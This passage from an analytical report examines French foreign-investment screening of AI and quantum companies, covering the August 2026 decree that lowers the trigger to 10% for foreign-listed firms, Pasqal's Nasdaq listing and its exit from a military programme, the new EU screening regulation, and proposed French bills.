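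- a published doctrine on economic security and technological sovereignty, with political backing;
- pension funds that could invest in industries important to sovereignty, which would require a reform of French pensions;
- permission for the agency that manages the state's shareholdings to reinvest its dividends in strategic companies;
- a criminal offence of industrial espionage;
- stronger rights for the state over private research that public money has helped to pay for;
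- a person responsible for economic security in each regional council.

They also suggested that air transport, medicines and cultural products might belong within the scope of economic security.

Joubioux writes that the decree is in line with several of the report's recommendations but does not name them. The extension of the 10% trigger isn't among the main recommendations that AFP lists. It may appear further down in the report, or the decree may fit the deputies' general call for a stronger system. The report is also unlikely to have prompted the decree. The government signed the decree nine days after the report's presentation, and it had to go through the Conseil d'État first, so officials had probably drafted most of it before the presentation.

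In July, Lescure asked SISSE to write the recommended public doctrine by the end of the year. Le Monde Informatique reports that the government presented it on 24 September.

Lescure and Thiériot both argued in July that share purchases are only one part of economic security. Lescure mentioned espionage and cybersecurity. Thiériot said the American government had asked Anthropic, the American AI developer, to stop making its newest models available in other countries. A French company that had built its product on such a model could lose access to it even if no foreigner bought shares in the company, and no screening threshold, at 10% or any other level, addresses that dependence.

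### Pasqal goes to New York

Pasqal is the best-documented example of a sensitive French company listed on a foreign exchange. It grew out of French public research and builds quantum computers that use lasers to hold atoms in place. According to École Polytechnique's *Pasqal, co-founded by Alain Aspect and Antoine Browaeys, makes its Nasdaq debut* (2026), two of the school's physicists, one a Nobel laureate, co-founded the company in 2019. Pasqal isn't an AI company, but quantum technologies are on the same ministerial list as AI, and the same research test applies to both.

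The company is small for its valuation. Its revenue in 2025 was €16.5 million, and it was losing money. It had seven machines in operation, four of them at national supercomputing centres in France, Germany, Italy and Canada.

Pasqal reached Nasdaq by merging with Bleichroeder Acquisition Corp. II, a blank-cheque company. Such a company has no business of its own, but raises money from the public, lists its shares and then merges with a private company, which takes over the listing. The Next Web's *French quantum startup Pasqal to list on Nasdaq via SPAC* (2026) reported the plan on 6 March, almost five months before the decree. The government did not mention Pasqal in the explanations that Joubioux and Patton report, and the timing doesn't show that the listing prompted the change.

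Trading began on 28 August, eleven days after the new rule took effect. The merger valued Pasqal at about $2 billion and left it with about $360 million in cash. Most of that money did not come from the stock market, because holders of more than 90% of Bleichroeder's public shares exercised their right to take their money back before the merger (FW.MEDIA, *PASQAL au Nasdaq*, 2026).

| Source of cash | Plan in May, if nobody withdrew | After the withdrawals |
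|---|---|---|
| Pasqal's own cash on 30 April | $144.6 million | $144.6 million |
| Bleichroeder's fund | $290.6 million | About $27 million |
| Convertible financing | $250 million | $250 million |
| Estimated costs | −$36 million | −$36 million |
| Total | About $649 million | About $386 million |

The last total is an estimate from the other figures. It is somewhat above the $360 million that Pasqal announced, possibly because the company had been spending money since April.

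The withdrawals are weak evidence that French red tape put investors off. FW.MEDIA points out that many investors in blank-cheque companies are arbitrage funds that hold the shares for a safe return and never intended to own a quantum company.

### What the 10% trigger means for Pasqal's investors

The listed company is Pasqal Holding SA (SA is the French abbreviation for a public limited company). If its research is covered, as seems very likely, then since the first day of trading any non-European investor has had to notify the government before passing 10%.

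Pasqal had already warned foreign investors in its filings that they would need French government approval for a large stake, as *Pasqal's $2bn Nasdaq bet comes with a French veto* (Dina, 2026) reported on 14 July. The article overstates this power by calling it a "kill switch", since the minister can stop certain purchases but can't shut the company down. More important for investors, the stake that triggered screening in a company listed only on Nasdaq was still 25% that day but had fallen to 10% five weeks later.

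At the merger valuation, 10% of Pasqal was worth about $200 million and 25% about $500 million. The decree therefore matters to an investor who wants to invest an amount in that range without taking control.

At first, an investor could hardly have bought 10% of Pasqal on the open market. Bleichroeder's fund held about $10 for each public share. At that price, $2 billion corresponds to some 200 million shares, and only 2.7 million public shares, a little over 1% of that number, were left after the withdrawals. Until existing shareholders started to sell, anyone who wanted 10% would have had to negotiate with one of them or with Pasqal itself. The government's scenario of an investor quietly buying up shares on an exchange fits a company with widely held shares much better.

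The convertible financing is a more realistic route. Suppose a single American fund had provided all $250 million and could convert it into shares at the $2 billion valuation. After converting, it would own $250 million of a $2.25 billion company, or 11.1%. Under the old rule, the fund could have converted without telling the Treasury, but under the new one it would have to notify the Treasury first. The real financing probably came from more than one investor, since Marchandon reports that Bpifrance took part in financing linked to the merger.

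The same rule would apply to a French AI developer listed only in New York, if it did covered work and the listed company was French. Neither Joubioux nor Patton names any such company that the government wanted to protect.

### Leaving the military programme

Listing in New York may have hurt Pasqal more than any screening rule. The company was one of five in Proqcima, a French military programme to develop quantum computers. The defence procurement agency signed framework agreements with all five in March 2024. The Ministère des Armées' *Lancement du programme Proqcima et notification d’accords cadres* (2024) set the goal of two French-designed prototypes by 2032.

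On 5 October 2026 Pasqal announced that it was leaving the military programme, citing a new strategy that gave more weight to commercial applications. La Tribune reported a different reason, according to an account of its article reposted on a stock-market forum (chabl, 2026, *Pasqal pépite du quantique éjecté d'un programme militaire*). In this account, the armed forces ministry removed Pasqal, with the support of the president's and prime minister's offices, because it feared that the Nasdaq listing put French control of the technology and its intellectual property at risk.

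La Tribune also reported that the state had warned Pasqal at the start of the year that listing on Wall Street could end its part in military programmes. Several ministries then offered Pasqal new public funding if it gave up the American listing, but it refused.

The two explanations are compatible. A company that expects to lose its military work has good reason to adopt a commercial strategy, and a company with a commercial strategy has less reason to give up Nasdaq to keep military work. Another possible explanation is the design of Proqcima itself. The French government planned it as a competition that would narrow from five companies to three within about four years and later to two, so three of the five were going to drop out anyway. But in the forum post's account, neither Pasqal nor La Tribune gave this as the reason.

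If La Tribune is right, parts of the French state had conflicting aims. The French government's *Souveraineté technologique* (2026), a press release of 22 May, still listed Pasqal among the companies in Proqcima and described it as one of France's world-class quantum firms. It also announced a doubling of the funding of defence and security contracts for the programme's next two phases and raised the programme's target from 128 to 1,024 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer. Meanwhile, Bpifrance was helping to finance the transaction that took Pasqal to New York.

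The episode also shows the limits of screening. The triggers depend on what an investor acquires, and none covers a French company's decision to list its shares abroad. The minister could have reviewed an investor who gained control or passed a threshold through the listing, but could not have forbidden the listing itself. The armed forces ministry did not face this limit because it could choose its suppliers.

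Pasqal had a modest amount of money at stake in the first stage of Proqcima. The programme started with €60 million for all five companies, or €12 million each if they shared it equally, while Pasqal had roughly €310 million in cash after the merger. Pasqal may lose much more in later contracts, and having a defence ministry as a customer is useful when approaching others.

Leaving Proqcima probably does not take Pasqal outside the screening rules, because the Treasury could easily find a sensitive use for the company's research. Pasqal's customers and partners include the defence group Thales and the electricity company EDF, according to École Polytechnique. The government also says that quantum computers could weaken widely used encryption, and the code treats cryptology as a sensitive activity.

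A French AI laboratory with military customers might face the same choice if it wanted to list in New York. A 10% notification is a minor inconvenience compared with losing its military contracts.

### How screening can make capital more expensive

Critics of screening worry about companies like Pasqal because these companies need large sums long before they make a profit, and much of that money is American. If an investor has to wait for permission, accept conditions or risk a refusal, it will pay less for the shares or invest in a company elsewhere. Screening can also lower the price investors get when they sell. Photonis, for example, was sold for 25% less after the minister refused the American buyer. A venture fund makes its money when it sells, so if fewer buyers will be able to bid for a company in ten years, the fund has reason to pay less for its shares today.

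This is a serious objection to the screening system as a whole, but a much weaker one to the August change. The Photonis deal was a sale of the whole business, which already needed approval under the older rules. The decree affects only stakes between 10% and 25% that do not bring control.

The direct cost of the fast track is also small. Suppose a French AI company listed on Nasdaq sells $100 million of new shares to an American fund, raising the fund's stake from 8% to 12%, and borrows the money at 5% a year while it waits.

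| Wait | Interest on $100 million at 5% a year |
|---|---|
| Two weeks (fast track) | About $190,000 |
| 20 weeks (full review) | About $1.9 million |

Uncertainty about the price could cost more than the interest. On Pasqal's first day of trading, its shares ranged from $13.08 to $20.10. A fund that agrees on a price and then waits two weeks risks the shares falling in the meantime, so it may ask for a discount. A 1% discount on the $100 million would cost the company $1 million, about five times the interest for those two weeks. If the fund thinks a full review is likely, it will want a larger discount, or it may buy just enough to stay at 10%, in which case the company raises less money and nothing appears in the Treasury's statistics.

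Conditions are another problem for a minority investor. A buyer with 64% of a company can promise to keep its servers in France, but a fund with 12% can't, because it doesn't run the company. The minister would have to set conditions on the fund's own behaviour, such as staying out of meetings about defence work or not asking for technical files. A purely financial fund could probably accept these, but they could defeat the purpose of the investment for an industrial investor that wants to develop products with the company.

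The rules also change quickly. Investors had 15 days' notice of the August change. Pasqal's backers announced their merger in March, when the trigger for screening was 25%, and completed it after the trigger had fallen to 10%. The change may not have affected any of them. But the French government has amended its screening rules almost every year since 2018, so an investor might reasonably expect further changes before it sells, and allow for them in the price.

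### What the investment figures show

Lecornu's government expected this objection and offered the fast track as its answer.

Defenders of screening can also point out that it has not closed France to foreign investors. Plassard cited a barometer of industrial investment that ranked France fourth in the world for 2021 to 2025, behind the United States, China and India, with $139 billion, or a third of all such investment in Europe. The 10% trigger for companies listed in Paris was in force throughout those five years.

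Those figures are little help in estimating the cost of the August change, because they end before it. They also cover industrial investment, including new factories, though a foreign company can set up a new business in France without approval. And they can't show how much more France would have received with lighter rules. Plassard's numbers are also hard to reconcile. He said France received $139 billion from abroad, then said that foreign investment was $166 billion, or 78% of all investment in France. The two amounts may use different definitions.

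The rise in screening filings since 2023 has a similar weakness. It shows that investors are still willing to go through the procedure, but it leaves out those who were put off and never filed.

A convincing measurement would compare similar companies inside and outside the rules, before and after a change. One change to study is the 10% trigger for companies listed in Paris, introduced in July 2020. A researcher could check whether non-European funds afterwards bought fewer stakes of 10 to 25% in covered companies than in others. But the pandemic was affecting health and technology companies differently from the rest of the market at the time. The state also doesn't publish which companies are covered, so the researcher would have to guess which group each company belongs in.

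The August 2026 change probably affects too few French companies for any statistical test of its effects. If only a handful are affected and one loses an investor, nobody will be able to tell whether the decree was the reason.

Research on foreign takeovers would be a poor guide to the effects of screening minority stakes. Takeover bidders usually pay a premium over the market price, and shareholders lose the chance to receive it if the state keeps bidders away. An investor buying 12% on an exchange pays roughly the market price, so shareholders have much less to lose. An estimate based on takeovers would therefore tend to exaggerate the damage from screening minority stakes. It could also miss the harm to young companies that can't find a large shareholder to support their next round of funding, which takeover studies don't measure.

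The first market evidence after August is also hard to interpret. Pasqal's shares closed their first day at $19.11, almost twice the blank-cheque company's last price, so the new trigger clearly did not deter every investor. But buyers that day were competing for very few shares, and hardly any of them can have been close to 10%, so they had no filing to make.

### Protection without money

Thiériot supports screening, but he was blunter than the government about the financial problem. After the decree came out, he wrote on X, in a post Joubioux quotes, that "protecting our companies is not enough" and that France must also give them the means to grow. Plassard told France 24 that the country had to stop being naive and defend its companies and know-how.

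Thiériot's point is stronger than the usual complaint about red tape, because it holds even if screening places no burden on investors. If a company needs $300 million and no French or European investor will provide it, the minister can approve an American investor or let the company run short of money. With a lower trigger, the minister learns about the American investor earlier but still has no other investor to turn to. LMB Aerospace was in this position, since no French fund had made an offer for it.

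FW.MEDIA describes Pasqal's listing as an attempt to avoid both underfunding and a sale to a foreign group. On that view, a Nasdaq listing can help keep a company French because it brings in many small foreign shareholders instead of one large owner, and the state learns through the 10% trigger if one of them starts to build a large stake. If La Tribune's report is accurate, the armed forces ministry saw the listing itself as the danger. A French AI company would want to know which view the government holds before choosing an exchange.

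The pension funds that the deputies propose as a source of French capital would require a reform of the whole pension system, then years of contributions before they had much to invest. Letting the state reinvest its dividends, as they also propose, would be quicker but would take money from whatever the state now spends those dividends on. The government has already committed another €1 billion to quantum computing for 2026 to 2030, but it will have to divide that among hardware, software, sensors, basic research and training. By comparison, Pasqal alone raised $250 million in convertible financing.

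Boursorama's *Concilier sécurité économique et investissements étrangers, l'exercice d'équilibriste de Bercy* (2026) reports that in September the economy ministry saw a growing threat from predatory foreign states and companies and was still looking for a way to tighten control without driving investors away.

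## What the rules leave out, and the reforms proposed or adopted

A foreign rival can obtain a French company's technology without buying any of its shares. Gustave Gauquelin, the head of the economic-security service SISSE, stressed this to the National Assembly's defence committee on 3 June 2026. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 73* (2026), the record of the hearing, gives his count of 750 alerts in 2025, about the same as in 2024 and three times the level of five years earlier. That comparison may overstate the rise, since Jolivet and de Lépinau put the 2020 number at about 340. Gauquelin also attributed part of the rise to better detection.

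Gauquelin told the deputies that his service dealt with much more than takeovers. Foreign competitors and governments also use lawsuits, cyberattacks, damaging publicity and job offers to key staff. Some insist on auditing French exporters and learn how the exporters make their goods. He thought it counterproductive to reduce economic security to screening, because companies may then believe they are safe as long as nobody tries to buy them.

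When a deputy asked whether the existing tools were still adequate, Gauquelin said that screening, export controls and the protection of laboratories were suited to their purposes, but that these purposes did not cover every threat. Screening also misses some investments, and a new EU law deals with part of that problem.

### The EU regulation of 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) replaces the 2019 regulation, which did not oblige governments to screen foreign investments. Negotiators agreed on the text on 11 December 2025. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* dates the Parliament's vote to 19 May 2026 and the Council's to 8 June. The regulation is dated 17 June 2026, entered into force on 16 July and applies from 17 January 2028. It does not cover investments that are complete or under review on that day.

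Every member state will have to require approval before a foreign investor completes a purchase in certain fields. The French list already includes many of these fields, but often defines them more narrowly.

| Field | What the regulation covers | French list now |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Research and development on certain general-purpose models and systems | Research and development intended for a sensitive activity |
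| Semiconductors and quantum technologies | Research, development and production | Research and development intended for a sensitive activity |
| Dual-use items in Annex I of the export-control regulation | Development, production and sale | Research and development intended for a sensitive activity |
| Military goods | Development, production and sale | Arms and war materiel |
| Transport, energy and digital infrastructure | Companies that the state itself judges critical | Essential infrastructure, goods and services |
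| Strategic raw materials | Exploration, extraction, processing, recycling, recovery and stockpiling | Extraction, processing and recycling of critical raw materials |
| Finance | Clearing houses, exchange operators, certain payment systems, large banks and similar institutions | No separate entry |
| Elections | Voter registers, voting systems and systems for counting results | No separate entry |

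The dual-use row matters to some AI companies because, from January 2028, a foreign buyer will need approval even for a company that only sells a program listed in Annex I. France can make most of these changes by decree, without Parliament, because the list of activities is in the regulatory part of the code.

The regulation also changes which investors count as foreign. The 2019 text covered only investments made directly from outside the EU. The new one adds purchases by an EU company that a foreign investor controls, directly or indirectly, such as a German firm with an American parent. France already looks at the whole chain of control, so the change will matter more in countries that don't.

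Two French rules may not fit the regulation. France exempts investors from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein from its percentage triggers, but the regulation defines a foreign investor as a person without EU nationality or a company organised under non-EU law. France also treats a minister's silence as a refusal, but the regulation requires the authority to hear the parties before it prohibits an investment and to base its decision on an analysis of the risk. A minister who lets the deadline pass may have done neither.

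The regulation sets minimum standards, but each government still makes its own decisions. In *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul*, A&O Shearman expects substantial differences between countries to remain. Governments must let other member states comment on certain cases, such as when a non-EU government controls the buyer, but can disagree with the comments if they explain why.

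### AI companies outside the French list

An AI company can fall outside the French research entry because it does no research, or because its research has no sensitive use in view. The regulation deals mainly with the second case. It requires approval if the company "conducts research in or develops artificial intelligence technologies" listed in an annex. The annex takes its definition of an AI system from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and then limits the entry to technology or know-how used for two groups:

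- general-purpose AI models, or AI systems based on them, "suitable for the development of space or defence application";
- "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or AI systems based on them.

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Broadly, such a model counts as having systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models.

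In the wording of the first group, "suitable" could describe both the models and the systems, or only the systems. It more likely describes both, because otherwise every general-purpose model would already belong to the first group, and there would be little reason to mention models with systemic risk in the second.

This could settle the question for the Paris laboratory in the earlier example, which trains large language models and has no sensitive project. The test in French law is what the research is intended for, while the tests in the regulation are what the model is suitable for or how capable it is. A laboratory can't avoid either of the regulation's tests by leaving defence out of its business plan. France will therefore probably have to drop the intended-use requirement for these models.

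The EU text is narrower than the French one in another respect. A model that only finds tumours in scans is not general-purpose, so the regulation does not require France to screen a purchase of the company that develops it. France may still screen it, because governments can go beyond the minimum. The final text adds the production of semiconductors and quantum technologies, as McDermott had expected, but not the production of AI.

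The phrase "AI systems based on such models" could cover many companies besides AI laboratories. Many start-ups build their products on the most advanced American models. If a firm "develops" an AI system when it builds a booking assistant for hairdressers on one of these models, a foreign buyer will need approval, even though the firm has trained nothing and has no sensitive customers. The regulation's preamble suggests a narrower reading, because it justifies the AI entry by the strategic importance of "certain" AI technologies. France will have to decide how broadly to interpret the phrase when it rewrites its list.

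Jolivet and de Lépinau deliberately go further in their fifth recommendation, which would add "new technologies and artificial intelligence" to the French list, together with data centres, digital platforms, social networks, banking and finance, culture and some property. This would bring in companies that run or sell AI without doing research. The objection is that AI is now an ordinary business tool, so an entry without limits would cover companies that make invoice-sorting software. A minister who wanted to block the sale of such a company would struggle to show the genuine and sufficiently serious threat that EU law requires. An entry limited to AI companies with sensitive customers or data would be easier to defend, but it would add less, because the existing entries for data and essential services already cover many of them.

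### Minority stakes in unlisted companies

A non-European investor can hold up to 25% of the votes in an unlisted French AI company without filing, provided it does not gain control. A 10% foreign stake triggers screening only if the company is listed on a qualifying exchange, although the deputy François Cormier-Bouligeon said at the June hearing that such a stake in a small defence company triggered it.

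A start-up worth €80 million might sell €20 million of new shares to an American fund, giving the fund a 20% stake. Like many venture investors, the fund would also get a board seat, where it may see research plans and hear which customers are about to sign. A fund that bought 12% of a company on Nasdaq would have far less access, but it would have to notify the Treasury.

The regulation may narrow this gap, but how far is unclear. It applies to investments that enable "effective participation in the management or control" of a company and excludes purely financial ones. According to its preamble, an investor can participate effectively without having the decisive say, for example through significant board representation. The American fund might well meet that test. But the preamble lets governments specify thresholds of voting rights, so France could argue that 25% is a permitted choice.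 The Commission could answer that allowing influential investors to buy into AI laboratories unscreened undermines the common minimum.

Jolivet and de Lépinau propose two changes. One would widen the concept of control to include decisive influence and some transactions that bring no control. The other would vary the thresholds by how sensitive the company is, so the state could set 10% for an unlisted laboratory working on military AI and keep 25% for the rest.

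The objections to both are about money and time. A start-up that spends €1 million a month would spend about €3.5 million during a full 15-week review, and some have less than that in the bank. A test based on influence would also be harder to apply than a percentage, because investors would have to work out whether each veto or reporting right counted. The deputy Jean-Louis Thiériot told the June hearing that France was already particularly demanding by international standards and had to stay attractive to foreign investors because it lacked pension funds of its own.

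Combining a varying threshold with the fast track would meet much of this objection. A two-week delay would cost the same start-up about €500,000 in cash, and only the most sensitive companies would face it. The Treasury's small screening office would still need more staff, which the two deputies also recommend.

### European funds with non-European money

Romain Tonussi, another deputy at the hearing, worried about European funds that benefit from EU rules while passing on capital from outside the EU. The French percentage triggers allow this because they depend on who controls a fund. A Luxembourg fund under independent European management could buy 30% of an unlisted AI laboratory with money mostly from a Gulf state, and nobody would have to file unless the stake gave it control.

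The new regulation does not close this gap. It covers foreign investors and the EU companies they control, but a passive investor in a fund does not control it. Authorities must examine hidden or opaque ownership, but only when assessing an investment the rules already cover. Government funding is a partial exception. The provisions on which cases member states must report to one another list "significant funding" among the ways a non-EU government may control an investor.

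Jolivet and de Lépinau's first recommendation would go further by varying the nationality test as well as the thresholds. For the most sensitive companies, the percentage triggers could then apply to European funds too.

This would be legally risky because France would be restricting investment between member states and, according to the regulation's preamble, investors under no foreign control do not cause the risks the regulation is meant to address. It could also deter European venture funds, which commonly raise some of their money outside Europe and are the investors France would most like its AI start-ups to find. A narrower rule might require a short notification only when a foreign state supplied a large part of a fund's money. It would not apply to money from pension schemes, but funds would still have to trace their money through several layers.

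A July 2025 National Assembly report on economic warfare, reposted in AASSDN's *Guerre économique rapport d'information de l'Assemblée nationale*, recommended that the screening authorities plan better for when investment funds sell their stakes.

### Companies that become sensitive after the deal

Suppose an American group buys a French company whose software scans supermarket shelves. The company does none of the work the rules cover, so the buyer needs no approval. Two years later, the company adapts the software to find vehicles in drone footage. The new work is sensitive, but there has been no new investment to review, and the minister can't attach conditions to the original one. The minister's power to issue orders has no time limit, but it applies only to investments that needed approval when the investor made them.

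This is more likely with AI than it was with valves or cables, because a company can often adapt a general model to a new purpose without building a factory or hiring a new team.

Jolivet and de Lépinau want the state to be able to intervene after a deal in a strategic sector if national security justifies it, as the British government can. The EU regulation contains two powers of this kind:

| Investment | How long the authority must be able to act after completion |
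|---|---|
| Needed approval, but the investor filed late or not at all | At least 24 months |
| Within the national rules, but needed no prior approval | At least 15 months and at most five years |

France already goes beyond the first. The second sounds like what the deputies want, but it may not oblige France to do much, because it applies to investments that are within a country's screening system but don't need prior approval. In France, nearly all investments within the system need it. The purchase of the supermarket company was outside the system, so France would have to widen its rules before the second could apply to a deal like that.

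Such a power would leave investors unsure for up to five years whether they could keep what they had bought, so they would pay less for it. It could also be unfair. In this example the American owner financed the military product, so a forced sale would take away something that did not exist when it invested. According to the regulation's preamble, intervention after completion also comes too late in the most sensitive fields, because the investor may already have seen the information.

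That last argument is stronger against replacing prior approval than against adding a later check, because a foreign owner can't have copied a military product before anyone developed it. The state could reduce the uncertainty by acting only when a company takes on new sensitive work, and by trying conditions before ordering a sale.

### Hiring, licences and cloud contracts

Cormier-Bouligeon gave the hearing three examples of transfers that screening misses: a cloud contract that places military design data with a non-European provider, research that leaves through academic cooperation, and an AI model that a company hands to a foreign subsidiary. He asked when the government would deal with them. Gauquelin gave no date but said his service was extending its detection to such cases and had already received alerts about some. He added that Parliament would have to consider which cases to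 prohibit and which to handle only with a warning.

Existing rules partly address this. Screening already applies to the purchase of some essential licences. Thomas Bertin, who works on technology controls at the prime minister's defence and security secretariat, told the deputies that EU export controls apply to software and know-how sent electronically. A company therefore needs an export licence to send a model to a subsidiary outside the EU if the model is on the dual-use list, but can generally send other models freely.

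Jolivet and de Lépinau recommend controls on outbound investment (investment by French companies abroad), which could cover some of these transfers. But a French AI company often needs an American office to find customers and engineers. If it needed permission to share its own technology with that office, it might move its headquarters instead.

Hiring is harder still to control. In June the Senate was examining a measure, already passed by the National Assembly, against the recruitment of researchers by foreign powers. Researchers would have to declare certain plans to work for a foreign state or institution, and the government could object. The measure is narrow:

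- it concerns only some restricted research areas, those where the risk is terrorism or the spread of weapons of mass destruction;
- it applies to researchers with significant experience and critical technical knowledge, and leaves out doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers;
- it exempts researchers from the EU and from the European Free Trade Association, which includes Switzerland and Norway.

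An American company that recruited ten engineers from a commercial AI laboratory in Paris would probably fall outside it. A broader version would cover more cases, but it would restrict people's freedom to change jobs, which might lead talented researchers to avoid French laboratories. Bertin said France should open its research as much as possible and protect it as much as necessary.

Jolivet and de Lépinau suggest making economic sovereignty a priority criterion for public contracts in strategic sectors, to reduce dependence on foreign providers. A ministry might then choose a French cloud for its AI systems, though it could pay more or get a weaker service. The criterion would not affect a private start-up's choice. No change to the investment triggers would address this kind of dependence, since a customer can rely on a cloud provider without either owning any part of the other.

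### A board of French nationals

In March 2026 two bills proposed changes to the French system. Plassard, Bazin and colleagues (2026) registered the first, bill 2558, *Proposition de loi de sécurisation de l'économie française*, on 3 March. The defence website Theatrum Belli explains the bill's four articles in a summary of the same title. One article would require any sensitive company with a foreign shareholder to set up a second board of only French nationals, which could veto decisions that might harm the nation's essential interests. A representative of the state would attend as an observer, and the minister could grant an exemption if they gave reasons.

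The idea comes from the July 2025 report on economic warfare, which proposed making such "proxy boards" general practice. Like a golden share, such a board can stop a harmful decision before the company carries it out. The minister had negotiated something similar for Exaion, and the bill would make it the rule.

As summarised, however, the bill sets no minimum stake, so a five-person AI start-up with a Canadian investor holding 3% would need a second board or an exemption. The requirement that every board member be French is also doubtful under EU law, because it would exclude a Belgian or a Spaniard with no foreign ties. The new regulation lets governments demand changes to a company's governance in response to a risk they have found in a particular investment, whereas the bill would require the board before anyone had looked for a risk. Jolivet and de Lépinau's version is easier to justify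 because it would write such arrangements into the code as an option, and only for defence.

The other articles do not concern screening. One would create a savings account to finance the defence industry. Money above €20,000 in a Livret A, the popular tax-free account, would move into it automatically. If 2% of all Livret A savings went there, the new account would hold nearly €10 billion. AI companies without defence work would presumably receive none of it. Another article would raise the fines under the 1968 blocking statute to €5 million or 10% of turnover for companies, and the last would limit banks' freedom to refuse to finance authorised arms exports.

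### More sectors and a larger role for Parliament

The second bill, number 2600 of 27 March, is the *Proposition de loi relative à la protection des intérêts stratégiques* (Juvin, 2026). It would rewrite Article L. 151-3, the basis of the screening system. The new article would cover activities that concern national security in economic, financial, energy, food, health, scientific and digital matters, as well as nuclear power and the media. It does not name AI, but it would bring in most AI companies because it also covers the processing or storage of personal data. That entry would cover almost every business with a customer list, unless the government narrowed it by decree, as the bill allows.

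The bill's provisions on oversight are more convincing. At present, the four senior members of parliament who can inspect files must act jointly. Juvin's bill would extend these powers to the defence committees, let each holder act alone, and allow any deputy or senator to propose an inspection. Holders could also ask for the conditions attached to an approval and the indicators used to check compliance. The minister would have to publish decisions, except for information covered by defence secrecy.

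Publication would also help investors, who now have few examples to learn from. But it could expose details of an AI company's sensitive customers that are commercially valuable without being defence secrets, and the bill leaves the method of publication to a decree. Lobbyists who tried to influence a screening decision would have to declare it or face a fine of up to €150,000.

In this bill, "reciprocity" applies only to requests for information. A non-EU government could ask France about an investment that affected its own security only if it let France make the same kind of request. The bill would not bar investors from countries that keep French investors out.

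Both bills went to the National Assembly's finance committee, and neither appears to have become law by December 2026.

### The 2025 recommendations and what has happened since

Both bills take up ideas from Jolivet and de Lépinau's report, whose 22 recommendations cover much more than the gaps in the list.

| Subject | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Which investments to screen (1–5) | Vary thresholds and nationality tests with sensitivity; allow intervention after a deal; include new sites and companies that foreigners set up; cover influence without control; add sectors |
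| Procedure (6, 7, 9, 15) | Hire more staff, including company lawyers; set out the interministerial procedure in a circular; charge investors a fee proportional to the deal; publicise advance rulings |
| Conditions (8) | Define them in the code, with standard indicators and the option of proxy arrangements in defence |
| Parliament and transparency (10–13) | Create a joint parliamentary delegation; remove obstacles to inspections; publish the main types of condition and how often the minister uses them; apply lobbying rules to contacts with the Treasury |
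| Wider economic security (14, 16–19) | Write a doctrine with anonymised decisions; control outbound investment; share information between services; favour sovereignty in public contracts; check foreign purchases of insolvent strategic companies |
| French capital (20–22) | Coordinate public investors when the minister refuses a buyer; use state dividends for strategic purchases; support investment funds open to the public |

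None of the 22 recommendations proposes the change that the government made in August 2026. The recommendation on varying thresholds comes closest, but it would sort companies by how sensitive they are, while the decree sorts them by where they are listed.

The Treasury does not appear to have issued new guidelines since August, and no draft decree to implement the EU regulation appears to have been published. On 24 September the government published its economic-security doctrine, which had been confidential. Le Monde Informatique reports that the doctrine lists AI among the sectors where France must keep control of critical technologies, and that it puts more emphasis than before on subcontractors and on start-ups that may become strategic.

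The doctrine does not change the triggers or the list of activities. Its purpose is broader than that of the screening power, because it aims to protect France's competitiveness and capacity for innovation as well as its security. If an AI start-up matters only for competitiveness, the state can offer it French money or advice but can't refuse a foreign buyer.
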